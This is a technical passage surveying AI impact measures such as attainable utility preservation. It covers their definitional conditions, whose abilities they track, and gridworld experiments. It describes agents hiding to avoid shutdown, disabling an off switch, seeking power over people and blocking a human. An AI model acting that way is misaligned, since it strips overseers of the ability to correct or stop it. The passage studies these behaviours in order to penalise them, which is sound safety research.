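If a machine is periodic, its average reward exists, but the sum of the differences between each reward and that average may not converge. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average is ½ and the running total of the differences alternates between ½ and 0. We can resolve this by averaging the running totals, which gives ¼ here, or by giving the machine a small chance of pausing at each step, which makes it aperiodic.

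Irreducibility is an awkward assumption for an impact measure, because it rules out irreversible change. Suppose a vase has a 1% chance of breaking at each step and nobody can mend it. A reward of 1 for each step the vase is whole then has a long-run average of 0. The relative value still exists, and for a whole vase it is 100, the expected number of steps before the vase breaks. But the total impact measurement of Pieroth and colleagues weights each state by its long-run share of time. States with a whole vase get zero weight, so an agent's ability to break the vase would not count. For irreversible harm, discounting or a finite horizon is the better choice. Pieroth and colleagues' general definition of influence allows either, since it requires only a well-defined Q-function.

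Requiring every action to have a positive probability also excludes optimal policies, which never choose an inferior action. Boltzmann policies meet this requirement, and Pieroth and colleagues use them in all their experiments. For an optimal policy, J is the same from every starting state under the milder condition that the system always ends up in the same connected group of states. Defining the relative values then also requires that this group be aperiodic or that we average the running totals.

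### A best value without a best policy

An optimal value can exist even if no policy achieves it. Suppose an agent may choose any whole number n = 1, 2, 3, … and receives 1 − 1/n. Its reward can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. If we define V\* as the smallest number that no policy exceeds, V\* is 1, and a measure that only subtracts one such value from another still works. But there is no optimal policy, so a designer can't simulate one to see how it would affect the rest of the world.

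The simplest fix is to allow only finitely many actions. Otherwise, the designer can choose a tolerance and accept any policy whose value is within that tolerance of the supremum. With a tolerance of 0.01, any n from 100 upwards is acceptable. If both values in a comparison fall short by at most 0.01, the impact is wrong by at most 0.01, so the designer should ignore impacts smaller than that. But the tolerance doesn't determine which n the agent picks, and this matters if choosing n also means building n machines.

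The weaker Boltzmann policy is undefined on this menu, even though the optimal value exists. Every option has a weight of at least 1, so the weights add up to infinity and can't be turned into probabilities.

### Ties between policies

There is often more than one optimal policy. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the door, one on each side of a table, and a vase is in the way on the right-hand route. The door reward is worth 8.1 by either route, so the tie doesn't affect V\*.

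Ties between actions do matter if the measure follows the policy. Suppose a designer wants to know what would happen to the vase if an agent that cares only about the door took over. The vase reward is worth 10 if that agent goes left and 1 if it goes right and breaks the vase on its first step. Since the agent is indifferent between the two, the designer needs a tie-breaking rule. A coin toss gives 5.5, and assuming the worst gives 1. Assuming the worst seems right for a safety check, while a coin toss makes more sense for a forecast.

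Near-ties are a related problem. The result jumps to 10 if the left route becomes slightly shorter, and to 1 if the right route does, so a small error in the reward function can change the result greatly. Pieroth and colleagues prove that their measures have no such jumps when policies change smoothly and the ergodicity assumption holds. Optimal policies don't change smoothly, because they switch actions as soon as another action has a higher value, whereas a Boltzmann policy shifts its probabilities gradually.

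### Weaker policies with more than one value

With discounting, the equations for V\* and for the value of any fixed policy each have only one solution. The equation for a Boltzmann policy can have several in a world with loops, because the policy and the values depend on each other.

Heitzig and Potham give an example in their 2025 paper. A person in a room gets a reward of 1 for each step they choose to stay, and nothing ever again once they leave. The discount factor is 0.99. Let p be the probability that they stay and V the value of being in the room:

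$$V=p\,(1+0.99\,V),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1+0.99V)}}$$

Staying is obviously better. But how much better depends on how likely the person is to stay at later steps, and that depends on how much better staying is. For β = 0.2, three pairs of numbers solve both equations:

| Probability of staying | Value of being in the room |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 0.93 | 12.3 |
| almost 1 | 100 |

In the first solution, the person expects to wander out soon, so staying for one more step seems worth little, and they do wander out soon. Heitzig and Potham call this the pessimistic assessment and compare it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Throwing the person out of the room has an impact of −1.7, −12.3 or −100, depending on the solution.

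At least one solution always exists. The equations continuously map any set of candidate values and probabilities to another set within the same limits, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set stays unchanged. The solution is unique if β is small enough or if the world has no loops. In a world without loops, one can calculate the values backwards from the end. Their 2026 paper assumes such a world.

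A designer can remove the loops by giving the episode a fixed length and including the time left in the state. In the example, this gives the pessimistic solution, with a value near 1.7 however long the episode is. The designer can instead derive the policy from an equation in which the value of a state is (1/β) ln Σ e^{βQ} rather than the average of the Q-values. With discounting, this equation has a unique solution for any β. The designer can then calculate the ordinary value of the resulting policy, which is about 100 in the example. Both methods make the measure well defined, but the second gives a value about sixty times the first. Choosing between them means making a claim about how people behave, which the designer should check against evidence.

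Heitzig and Potham also considered starting from β = 0, where there is only one solution, and following that solution as β increases. In their example, the path turns back towards smaller β partway along, so they doubt that the method always works.

### What the other agents do

If a world contains other agents, an agent's attainable utility depends on what they do. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. There are three equilibria, in which neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin to pick a side. Now suppose a machine locks the first car's steering so that the car can only keep right.

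| The other driver | First driver's value before | Value after | Impact of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| keeps left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rewards and the rules of the road are the same in every row, so they can't determine the impact. The values in the table also hold only if the other driver doesn't react. If a driver who used to keep left notices the locked steering and changes sides, the impact is 0 again.

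The designer can use the convention that people actually follow, adopt a rule for selecting an equilibrium, or report the whole range, here from −1 to 0. The actual convention is the obvious choice if the designer has data on how the others behave. The designer must also decide whether the others keep their old behaviour in the counterfactual or adapt to it.

Heitzig and Potham avoid selecting an equilibrium. In the 2025 model, people start from fixed beliefs about one another and a worst-case assumption about the robot, so the robot can work out each person's behaviour separately, before it has chosen its own policy. If the norm is to keep right, the robot predicts that nearly everyone will, and so it keeps right too. In the 2026 model, Heitzig and Potham take as given how people behave for each goal. People can respond to the robot's past actions but not to its plans, which they can't see.

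The drawback is that the beliefs can be wrong. If the first driver expects the second to keep left, and the second expects the first to keep right, they act on those beliefs and collide. The model still gives a definite answer, but its accuracy depends on the beliefs the designer put in. The definition is also still partly circular, because people's power depends on what the robot will do, and the robot chooses what to do by its effect on people's power. Calculating backwards resolves this in a world without loops. In other worlds, Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that learning will converge.

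### A counterfactual that makes sense

"The world without the AI" can mean two things. A designer can *condition* on the AI being off by looking only at the possible worlds in which it is off. Or the designer can *intervene* by taking the world as it is, switching the AI off, and working out what follows.

Conditioning on the AI being off requires some chance that it is off. If it is certain to be on, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start signal through an unstable gas. The chance of failure can be as small as one in a billion, because a conditional expectation doesn't depend on how likely its condition is. At that rate, though, nobody could estimate the result by observing failures.

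Comparing worlds in full detail causes another problem with zero probabilities. Every completely described world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so it has probability zero under one of the two conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare coarse descriptions that are possible under both conditions. For the same reason, when they compare expected utilities given further facts, they use only facts that are compatible with both conditions.

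Intervening works even if the AI is certain to be on, but it requires a causal model, which describes what depends on what. The two methods can give different results. Suppose storms occur on 1% of days, always block the start signal, and cut a factory's output from 100 to 20. Nothing else blocks the signal, and the AI has no effect on the factory.

| | Output with the AI on | Output with the AI off | Impact |
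|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| Intervening | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0 |

Conditioning on whether the AI is turned on gives it credit for good weather if the two are correlated. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a causal comparison may be better for measuring consequences rather than evidence, but they use conditional probability for simplicity. The gas in their setup makes the causal and conditional comparisons agree if whatever disturbs it affects nothing else that matters, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

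Even a perfectly random failure has consequences. If the AI doesn't start, its designers will probably doubt their estimate of the failure rate and try again, so the case "without the AI" becomes one where the AI starts a little later. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, partly so that people can't see whether it is running. This removes one difference between the two cases that doesn't come from the AI's decisions.

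The same distinction applies to single actions. If an agent's deterministic policy never chooses the no-op, that action has probability zero, so one can't condition on it. AUP instead intervenes by setting the action to the no-op and computing the result from the transition probabilities. If the agent learns those probabilities from records of past behaviour, the state must include anything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, or the storm problem will recur.

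### A harmless no-op

AUP also needs a no-op that is a reasonable standard of comparison, which the car on the winding road lacks. Suppose the car is coming to a bend and there is one auxiliary reward. Steering round the bend keeps its value at 10, while doing nothing causes a crash that lowers it to 1. The scaled penalty for steering is then (10 − 1)/1 = 9, while deliberately driving into a tree, which also leaves a value of 1, has no penalty.

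A simple test for such states is to flag every state in which a no-op reduces the agent's optimal value by much more than a one-step delay would. If a no-op gives no reward and leaves everything as it was, it only delays the agent by one step, so the agent loses a share 1 − γ of its optimal value, or 10% with γ = 0.9. In the car, the agent loses 90% by taking the no-op.

The test doesn't determine what to do about them. In the earlier example of an agent that can hide to avoid being switched off, hiding was also worth 10 and the no-op was worth 1. The designers want to penalize hiding but not steering. Because the values are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only those values can distinguish the two, so the designers have to supply the default.

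*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to do this. The agent's utility for an action a in situation X is the outcome minus a weighted harm rate:

$$R(a)=Y(a)-\beta\cdot HR(X;a,a')$$

Here a′ is a reference action, which the designer specifies in advance or obtains from a baseline policy, and β is a penalty weight. For the car, a′ could be "stay in the lane". For a patient with an early-stage disease, it could be a treatment less invasive than surgery. The reference action must be possible in every state, so "stay in the lane" needs a substitute where the road has no lanes. Choosing it also involves a judgement about what the agent owes to others, since standing still on a beach is harmless if the agent is a passer-by but not if it is the lifeguard.

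### Scale and averaging

The scale in the AUP penalty is zero if doing nothing puts every auxiliary goal out of reach. It can also be zero if some rewards are negative, since values such as +5 and −5 cancel. Positive auxiliary rewards rule out both cases, but the scale can still be very small, as in the car example if the crash left a value of 0.01. A designer can set a minimum for the scale, but has to change it whenever the units of reward change.

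Multiplying all auxiliary rewards by 10 is a quick test of whether the measure depends on their units. With a Boltzmann policy, the scaled penalties stay the same only if the designer also divides β by 10.

Heitzig and Potham apply a similar test to their robot. If some new uncertainty multiplies everyone's chance of reaching every goal by the same factor, the robot should behave as before. With ζ = 2, halving all of a person's chances lowers their power by 2 bits in every situation, so the differences between situations don't change. In the 2025 paper, however, the same change multiplies all the robot's own values by a common factor, which would change a Boltzmann policy's behavior. For two actions with values Q of −1 and −2, a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 prefers the better one by about 2.7 to 1. If both values become ten times as large, the ratio rises to about 22,000 to 1. Heitzig and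 Potham therefore make each action's probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), which gives a ratio of 2 to 1 in both cases.

A measure such as POWER also needs a finite average over the reward distribution, and the average can be infinite even if every value is finite. Suppose the size of the reward is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, which is therefore infinite. An estimate from random samples would keep growing as the sample grew. Keeping all rewards between 0 and 1 prevents this. An infinite list of goals, such as Turner's set of all computable utility functions, needs weights with a finite sum, because no distribution gives infinitely many goals the same positive probability.

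The last condition concerns unreachable goals. Suppose a designer measures a person's power by adding up the logarithms of their abilities. An unreachable goal has an ability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so one such goal would outweigh everything else the person can do. Raising abilities to a negative power causes the same problem. In the 2026 paper, requiring that a common delay not change the ranking leaves only positive powers, negative powers and logarithms. Heitzig and Potham rule out the last two because they are undefined at zero.

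Positive powers keep each term well defined, but the human-power metric takes the logarithm of the sum, which is minus infinity if the person can't reach any goal. The 2026 paper prevents this by requiring that every state belongs to at least one possible goal. A person in any state has therefore already reached a goal, so their power is never below 0 bits. The 2025 paper requires only that every possible course of events fulfils at least one goal. This weaker condition allows negative values, such as the −1 bit for a person who has to guess between two unlabelled buttons.

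The weaker condition can also fail. Suppose a perfectly rational person can get A or B only by instructing a colleague. They believe the colleague is obedient, but the colleague always does the opposite, so the person always gets the one they don't want. Every course of events fulfils a goal, yet the person's ability is zero for both. A small chance of giving the wrong instruction would make both abilities positive.

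Heitzig and Potham also mention another repair, adding a small constant to the sum before taking powers. This keeps everything finite, but the constant then determines how much a powerless person counts. With ξ = 1 and a constant of 0.001, the robot gives someone who can reach no goal about 1,000 times the weight of someone who can reach one goal for certain. With a constant of 0.01, it gives them about 100 times the weight.

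### Checklist

The table shows which conditions each version of the measure needs. Comparing whole agents requires more conditions, and Armstrong's version has eleven assumptions of its own.

| Condition | Optimal policy | Weaker policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite values: limited rewards with discounting, or a finite horizon with the time left in the state | Needed | Needed |
| If using average reward: one long-run average from every start, and relative values that settle | Needed, but positive probability for every action is impossible | Needed; a Boltzmann policy in an ergodic world meets it |
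| The policy exists | Only if the measure follows the policy | Needed; a Boltzmann policy requires finitely many actions or weights with a finite sum |
| A rule for ties | Only if the measure follows the policy | Needed if the policy picks a single best action; a Boltzmann policy splits ties evenly |
| One solution for the values | Automatic with discounting | Automatic for a fixed policy with discounting; needs checking for a Boltzmann policy in a world with loops |
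| Fixed behaviour for other agents, or a selected equilibrium | Needed if there are other agents | Needed if there are other agents |
| Positive probability of the counterfactual, or a causal model | Needed | Needed |
| A no-op or other default that exists and is harmless | Needed if the baseline uses it | Needed if the baseline uses it |
| A scale above zero | Needed if the measure divides by one | Needed if the measure divides by one |
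| No dependence on the units of reward | A suitable scale is enough | A Boltzmann policy also needs β adjusted to the units |
| A finite average over rewards | Needed if the measure averages over a distribution | Needed if the measure averages over a distribution |
| No logarithm or negative power of zero | Needed if the measure uses either | Needed if the measure uses either, as the human-power metric does |

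## Deciding whose ability is measured

Even a well-defined measure can track the wrong agent's abilities. The Q-values in the AUP penalty measure the machine's own ability, but the designers want to protect people. Daniel Filan raised this problem with Turner in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). If a robot breaks a vase, the vase's owner can no longer put it on the table, so Filan asked why the penalty should measure what the robot could have done with it.

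### Why Turner measures the machine

The objection is awkward for Turner because it starts from his own account of impact:

1. An event has impact on a person when it changes how well that person can get what they want.
2. To prevent catastrophes by limiting impact, one should therefore penalise the machine for changing the *person's* attainable utility.
3. The machine's reward differs from what the person wants, since otherwise nobody would need an impact measure.
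4. AUP limits changes in what the machine can attain, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 implies that the person's attainable utility will then hold steady.

Turner's practical answer is that designers know the machine's actions, whereas nobody knows how to write down everything a person could do. He adds that the machine's ability can set a minimum for the person's. If people can still correct the machine, and it can still do the right thing, they can tell it to pursue the goal they should have given it. For example, if a robot can still bring the vase to the table, its owner has a way to get it there.

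The floor exists only for goals that a machine can pursue on someone's behalf. Turner gives drinking coffee as an exception, since a robot might be able to drink more of it per minute than a person can, but that doesn't help the person. The floor also disappears if the machine stops accepting correction, which is one of the things the penalty is meant to prevent.

His more ambitious answer is a conjecture that when the best policy for a badly chosen goal is disastrous for people, it is usually because the policy involves gaining power. Unless a machine wants to hurt people for its own sake, it has a reason to take control from them only if it can use that control for its own goal. As long as people keep control of the future, their long-run prospects remain fairly good. If this is right, limiting the machine's power protects everybody, whatever they want, and the designers don't need to know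 who those people are.

This assumes, first, that the penalty keeps the machine's power low. One critic doubted that it would, unless it was so heavy that the machine did nothing, because working towards a goal over time normally means becoming better able to reach it. Turner replied that one can tell a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without expanding production capacity. The critic asked whether the manager may then repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. Turner thought these were good questions and had no ready answer.

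The argument also assumes that when people lose ability, the machine gains some. Turner mentions an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war, a catastrophe that involves no power-seeking. He also imagines a traumatic event that leaves only humans unable to get what they want. A machine that caused such an event could still do everything it could do before, so its AUP penalty would be zero. These cases don't refute the conjecture, which is about what machines have a reason to do. But a machine can break a vase without having a reason to want it broken. The conjecture therefore offers little protection against ordinary side effects, and AUP has to rely on the machine and the people needing the same things.

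Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the premise that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. If so, an instruction to keep a machine's power low won't always have a definite meaning.

A machine with little power of its own can still shift power from one person to another. A reader of Turner's posts gave the example of an AI that invents a much better solar cell and makes its owner richer at other people's expense. Turner agreed that the idealised form of AUP does not directly penalise power gained for the user. At best, it protects people from the machine but not from its owner.

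### Putting other people into the reward

*Be Considerate* measures the effect on other people directly, through the bonus that the machine receives when it finishes its task. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version with a separate list of possible value functions for each person. At the machine's last step its reward is

$$\alpha_1\,r_1+\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

and at every earlier step it is just α₁r₁. Here r₁ is the machine's own task reward, s′ is the final state, and V⁽ⁱ⁾ⱼ is one of the value functions that person i might have, with probability P(Vᵢⱼ). Each person has a separate caring coefficient αᵢ. The value functions reflect each person's own abilities as well as their goals, so a shelf that is within reach for one person can be out of reach for another.

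Without discounting or a baseline, the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is the special case where every value function is the machine's own optimal one, so the two methods can be compared directly. Alamdari and colleagues did this in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares food and another uses the kitchen afterwards. Each cell of the table gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the second, relative to each doing its task from the initial state without considering anyone else.

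| Scenario | Task reward only | First agent's own ability | Second agent's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the first agent has to close the fridge or the remaining ingredients spoil. Both agents need the ingredients, so it makes no difference whose ability the reward uses. In Peanut, the second agent has an allergy. An agent that imagines itself cooking next spends one step wiping the kitchen down, but only an agent that considers the allergy spends two steps disinfecting it. In Salt, the first agent is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter second agent needs an extra step to get it. In Cookies, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the second agent two steps of preheating.

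These scenarios were designed to bring out the difference, and the first agent knew the second agent's value function exactly. So the results show that measuring an agent's own ability can fail people with different bodies and needs, but not how often it would. They also leave open Turner's question of how a machine would learn those values.

A variant replaces value functions with skills. The machine's reward includes α₂ times the probability that the next person will be able to start what they want to do. In a simulated building, five people may each need a key to collect a parcel, and the machine can leave the key in one of three places. Two of them can enter the nearest room, four can enter the next, and all five can reach the common area. Each step lowers the machine's reward by 1. With α₂ = 1, access for two more people is worth 0.4, so the machine leaves the key in the nearest room.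 With α₂ = 5, the same access is worth 2, so it walks to the second room. With α₂ = 25, access for the fifth person is worth 5, so it walks to the common area.

### Adding up over people

When a measure covers several people, the designer has to decide how to combine their abilities into one number. Suppose a robot can leave a shared trolley in any of three places, and each person's value is minus the number of steps they have to walk to it. We ignore the robot's own effort.

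| Place | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average steps | Most steps | Average, no credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the lift | 2 | 2 | 11 | **5** | 11 | 8.3 |
| In the hall | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6.7 |
| Where it stands now | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 | 7 | **5.7** |

The lift is best on average, the hall is best for the worst-off person, and not moving the trolley is best under a rule that counts losses but not gains. (The last column uses the larger of each person's old and new number of steps.) Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with six agents and a doll. When the reward used the average, the machine left the doll near the majority. When it used the worst case, the machine minimised the distance for whoever was furthest away. When it gave no credit for improvements, the machine didn't move the doll, because moving it would have hurt one agent. When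 it used the machine's own ability, the machine left the doll by its own door.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds two more rules. A generalised Gini rule gives more weight to people who are worse off without ignoring the rest. With weights of ½ for the person who walks furthest, ⅓ for the next and ⅙ for the last, the three places score 6.5, 6 and 6.3 steps, so the hall is the best choice. The other rule is a vote within each group. In the example, a majority vote would choose the lift, since Ann and Ben both prefer it.

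When the machine is unsure what people want, the basic worst-case rule takes the lowest of all the value functions with nonzero probability, so a 1% chance that somebody hates the hall counts as much as a certainty. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a less extreme rule, which first averages over the uncertainty about each person and then takes the worst-off person.

Separate weights make it possible to favour one person, sometimes leaving another worse off. In an experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through. A machine that ignores the owner walks through the garden, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 goes round. With a weight of 10, the machine builds a fence, even though it loses 50 by doing so, because keeping a third agent out of the garden spares the owner 20, which now counts as 200.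 The third agent then has to take the long way too. Alamdari and colleagues also warn that a negative weight could be misused to make the machine harm someone on purpose.

A higher caring coefficient doesn't always make the group better off either. The 2021 version of the paper has a test in which two agents work at the same time and share one key. The first agent also receives α₂ times the second's reward at every step, not only at the end. If it keeps the key, the two agents score −24 and −123. Returning the key lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it returns the key for any α₂ above 1/90. Above α₂ = 1, it lets the other agent go first, which lowers its own score by 8 and raises the other's by 8, leaving their total unchanged. In a related test where the agents take turns, a high coefficient made the first agent carry so much extra material for the second that their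 average reward fell.

All of these sums assume that one person's units are comparable with another's. If Ann's value function used half-steps instead of steps, her numbers would double and she would count for more in the average. The caring coefficients can correct for this, but Alamdari and colleagues concede that the right ones may be hard to find.

### What a person can guarantee

A machine can also reduce what people can do just by advising them, if they come to rely on its advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines human power for this case. At each step, the person follows the machine's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had planned. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app on 30% of days.

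The definition begins with a person who acts alone. Each policy leads to a pattern of discounted time spent in each state and on each action. The feasible set, F(x), contains every pattern the person can produce from state x. State x gives at least as much power as state y if F(x) contains F(y). Equivalently, the person's best achievable value is at least as high from x as from y for *every* utility function.

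This comparison needs no assumption about what the person wants, but it often can't rank one situation above another. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel. Similarly, in the corridor with a locking door, the left and right goals are worth 0.81 each from the middle, but 0.9 and 0 from behind the door, so neither position ranks above the other.

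With an adviser in the picture, what the person can bring about depends on what the adviser says. Oberman therefore counts only what the person can guarantee:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

Here u is a utility function, π is the person's own plan, which cannot depend on the advice, and σ is the adviser's choice of messages. The person's power is the collection of these values, one for each u. Suppose the driver chooses between two routes every day. The preferred route is worth 1 and the other 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Alone, the driver can get 10. With ε = 0.3, the worst advice sends the driver the wrong way on 30% of days, so the guaranteed value is 7.

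The measure stays at 7 even if the app always recommends the preferred route and the driver gets 10. Oberman defends this with the republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere at will, whether or not they do. This seems reasonable for a safety measure, because designers often can't tell a helpful adviser from one that is waiting for a chance to interfere, but it is a poor way to judge whether advice is useful. The definition also leaves out a driver who hears the recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route, so it can understate the power of people who think about the advice they get.

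Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting. It should not depend on a probability distribution over rewards. It should track the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of being in a good state. It should be exactly zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect, and equal the power of a direct agent when the person always complies. Finally, it should support subtracting what a person can still attain from what they could attain at the start.

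POWER, the average optimal value over a distribution of rewards, fails these conditions because it requires a distribution and mixes control with luck. If every state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 0.5. If that state's reward is instead uniform between 0.9 and 1, the agent has a POWER of 0.95, though it still has no choices. POWER does agree with the feasible-set comparison wherever that comparison ranks a pair. For all other pairs, such as the two positions in the corridor, the ranking depends on the distribution.

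The objection about luck also applies to Oberman's measure once it is reduced to a single number. Oberman calculates a person's loss from the guaranteed value for only the utility function the person started with, so someone locked in a room they happen to love would score very well. Only the full collection of values, which includes those for utility functions the person doesn't have, would show that they can't leave.

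### "This agent" and facts about the world

Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* also distinguishes *indexical* measures, which refer to "this agent" much as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking, from *non-indexical* measures, which refer only to facts about the world. AUP is indexical because it depends on what this particular machine could achieve. Armstrong's example of a non-indexical measure is "twenty billion questions", which compares the expected values of a huge number of variables in the actual and baseline states. If one of the variables is the air pressure in Dhaka, a change in it counts the same whoever caused it.

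The reference to "this agent" can enter AUP through the reward and through the attainable utility. Two machines with the same reward for drinking coffee will compete for the coffee, because "I drink it" describes a different event for each of them. A designer can avoid this by rewarding the event itself, such as "somebody presses the red button" instead of "I press the red button". But the attainable utility of that reward is still how well *this* machine could get the button pressed, so the measure remains indexical and can miss the ability of another system that the agent has set up.

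The bonus in *Be Considerate* depends on the final state and on other people's value functions. A loss to Ann therefore counts the same whoever or whatever caused it, so this gap doesn't appear in the same form. But the designer has to supply a way to find Ann in the machine's description of the world and an estimate of what she can do there, whereas the machine can identify its own actions without such help. The extra work seems worth doing in a kitchen with a few known users. For a system that acts across the internet, nobody could list the people it might affect, and the machine's own ability may be the only one anyone can compute.

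## Estimating the measure and setting its weight

In most experiments with AUP, the agent learns the auxiliary values by trial and error. The designer then chooses the penalty weight λ. A poor choice can make even an accurate measure useless, because the agent either ignores the penalty or does nothing.

### Learning the values

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for every state and action, and corrects an estimate after each step. Turner and colleagues use one table for each auxiliary reward and one more for the penalised reward. At every step the agent does the following:

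1. It takes an action a in state s and observes the next state s′.
2. It updates the table of every auxiliary reward i:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

3. It computes the scaled penalty from the entries for a and for the no-op in these tables.
4. It subtracts λ times the result from the task reward, and uses this penalised reward to update the last table in the same way.

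The learning rate α sets how far an estimate moves towards the new figure. In the corridor with two goals, a robot that has stepped through the archway is one step from the left goal. That goal is worth 0.9 from there, so the new figure for the archway is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A single step updates all the tables, because the formula uses the best next action for each reward, whatever the agent does next. So the agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, though it does have to try the no-op in every state, since every penalty depends on it.

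Turner and colleagues' proof that the penalty and these values converge assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a scale that settles at a positive number. The agent must also keep trying every action, and the learning rates must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops. The experiments used a constant rate of 1, which breaks the last condition, but this does no harm where an action always has the same result. The proof shows convergence first for the auxiliary values, then for the penalty computed from them, and finally for the values of an agent trained on a reward that has almost stopped changing.

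### What errors do to the penalty

The convergence result assumes unlimited training. After a finite amount, every estimate is somewhat wrong, and these errors matter because the penalty depends on small differences between large numbers. If each Q-value is off by at most e, the difference between two of them can be off by as much as 2e, and a penalty with N auxiliary rewards can be off by as much as 2Ne.

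Suppose every estimate in the corridor may be off by up to 0.05. The true raw penalty for the archway is 0.1539, but the learned penalty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.354. For the locking door, the true penalty is 0.81 and the learned one would fall between 0.629 and 1.01. The robot would still rank the locking door as the more drastic action, but its estimate of the archway's penalty would be very rough.

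Errors also bias the penalty upwards, because the absolute value makes errors in either direction add to it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, an action that changes nothing still gets an average raw penalty of 0.056 per reward. With the corridor's scale, the scaled penalty is 0.077. Using more auxiliary rewards makes this figure vary less but does not lower it. The no-op always has a penalty of exactly zero, because the agent compares the no-op with itself, so noisy estimates favour doing nothing.

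*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests that future work learn the difference between two values directly, instead of learning each value and subtracting. One reason to do this is that errors the two estimates share cancel out in the difference.

Errors in the penalty carry over into the agent's plans. If the penalised reward is wrong by δ at every step, the values can be wrong by δ/(1 − γ), which is 250δ at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. An early result may have been an example. In *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner reports that, at one setting of the impact budget, an agent stopped a human from eating sushi. Agents that planned ahead with the same learned values and the same budget behaved well. Turner suspected that the online learning process was the cause, and later confirmed it.

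### Five gridworlds

The main 2019 experiments used five small levels. In each, the agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps.

| Level | Task | Side effect or fault |
|---|---|---|
| Options | reach the goal | pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good |
| Damage | reach the goal | bumping into a pacing human |
| Correction | reach the goal | disabling an off switch that would end the episode after two steps |
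| Offset | rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | putting it back afterwards |
| Interference | reach the goal | blocking a pallet on its way to a human |

The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points for causing the side effect, but the agent could not see this penalty. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

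In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random and trained the agent for 6,000 episodes. The agent moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes, then usually took the action with the best penalised value. The standard λ was 0.67. They then gave the learned auxiliary values to agents that planned with a perfect model, and changed one design choice at a time. A tick marks the best outcome.

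| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, learned without a model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, planning with rollouts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Same, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Same, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Same, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

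Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and it failed the same two levels that AUP fails with those choices. Turner and colleagues therefore expect it to pass all five levels with AUP's baseline and absolute changes. So the table is good evidence for AUP's baseline and absolute changes, but not for preferring random rewards to reachability. The argument for random rewards is that they take less computation. Reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is feasible with the 19 or so states of Correction but not with a billion.

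With a low discount factor, the agent that learned without a model incurred a large penalty just for moving, because its auxiliary values depended mostly on the squares nearby. The best discount factor in Options was about 0.996. With a discount factor closer to 1, the auxiliary values took too much experience to learn. The agent caused side effects when λ was small and never finished the task when λ was above 1.

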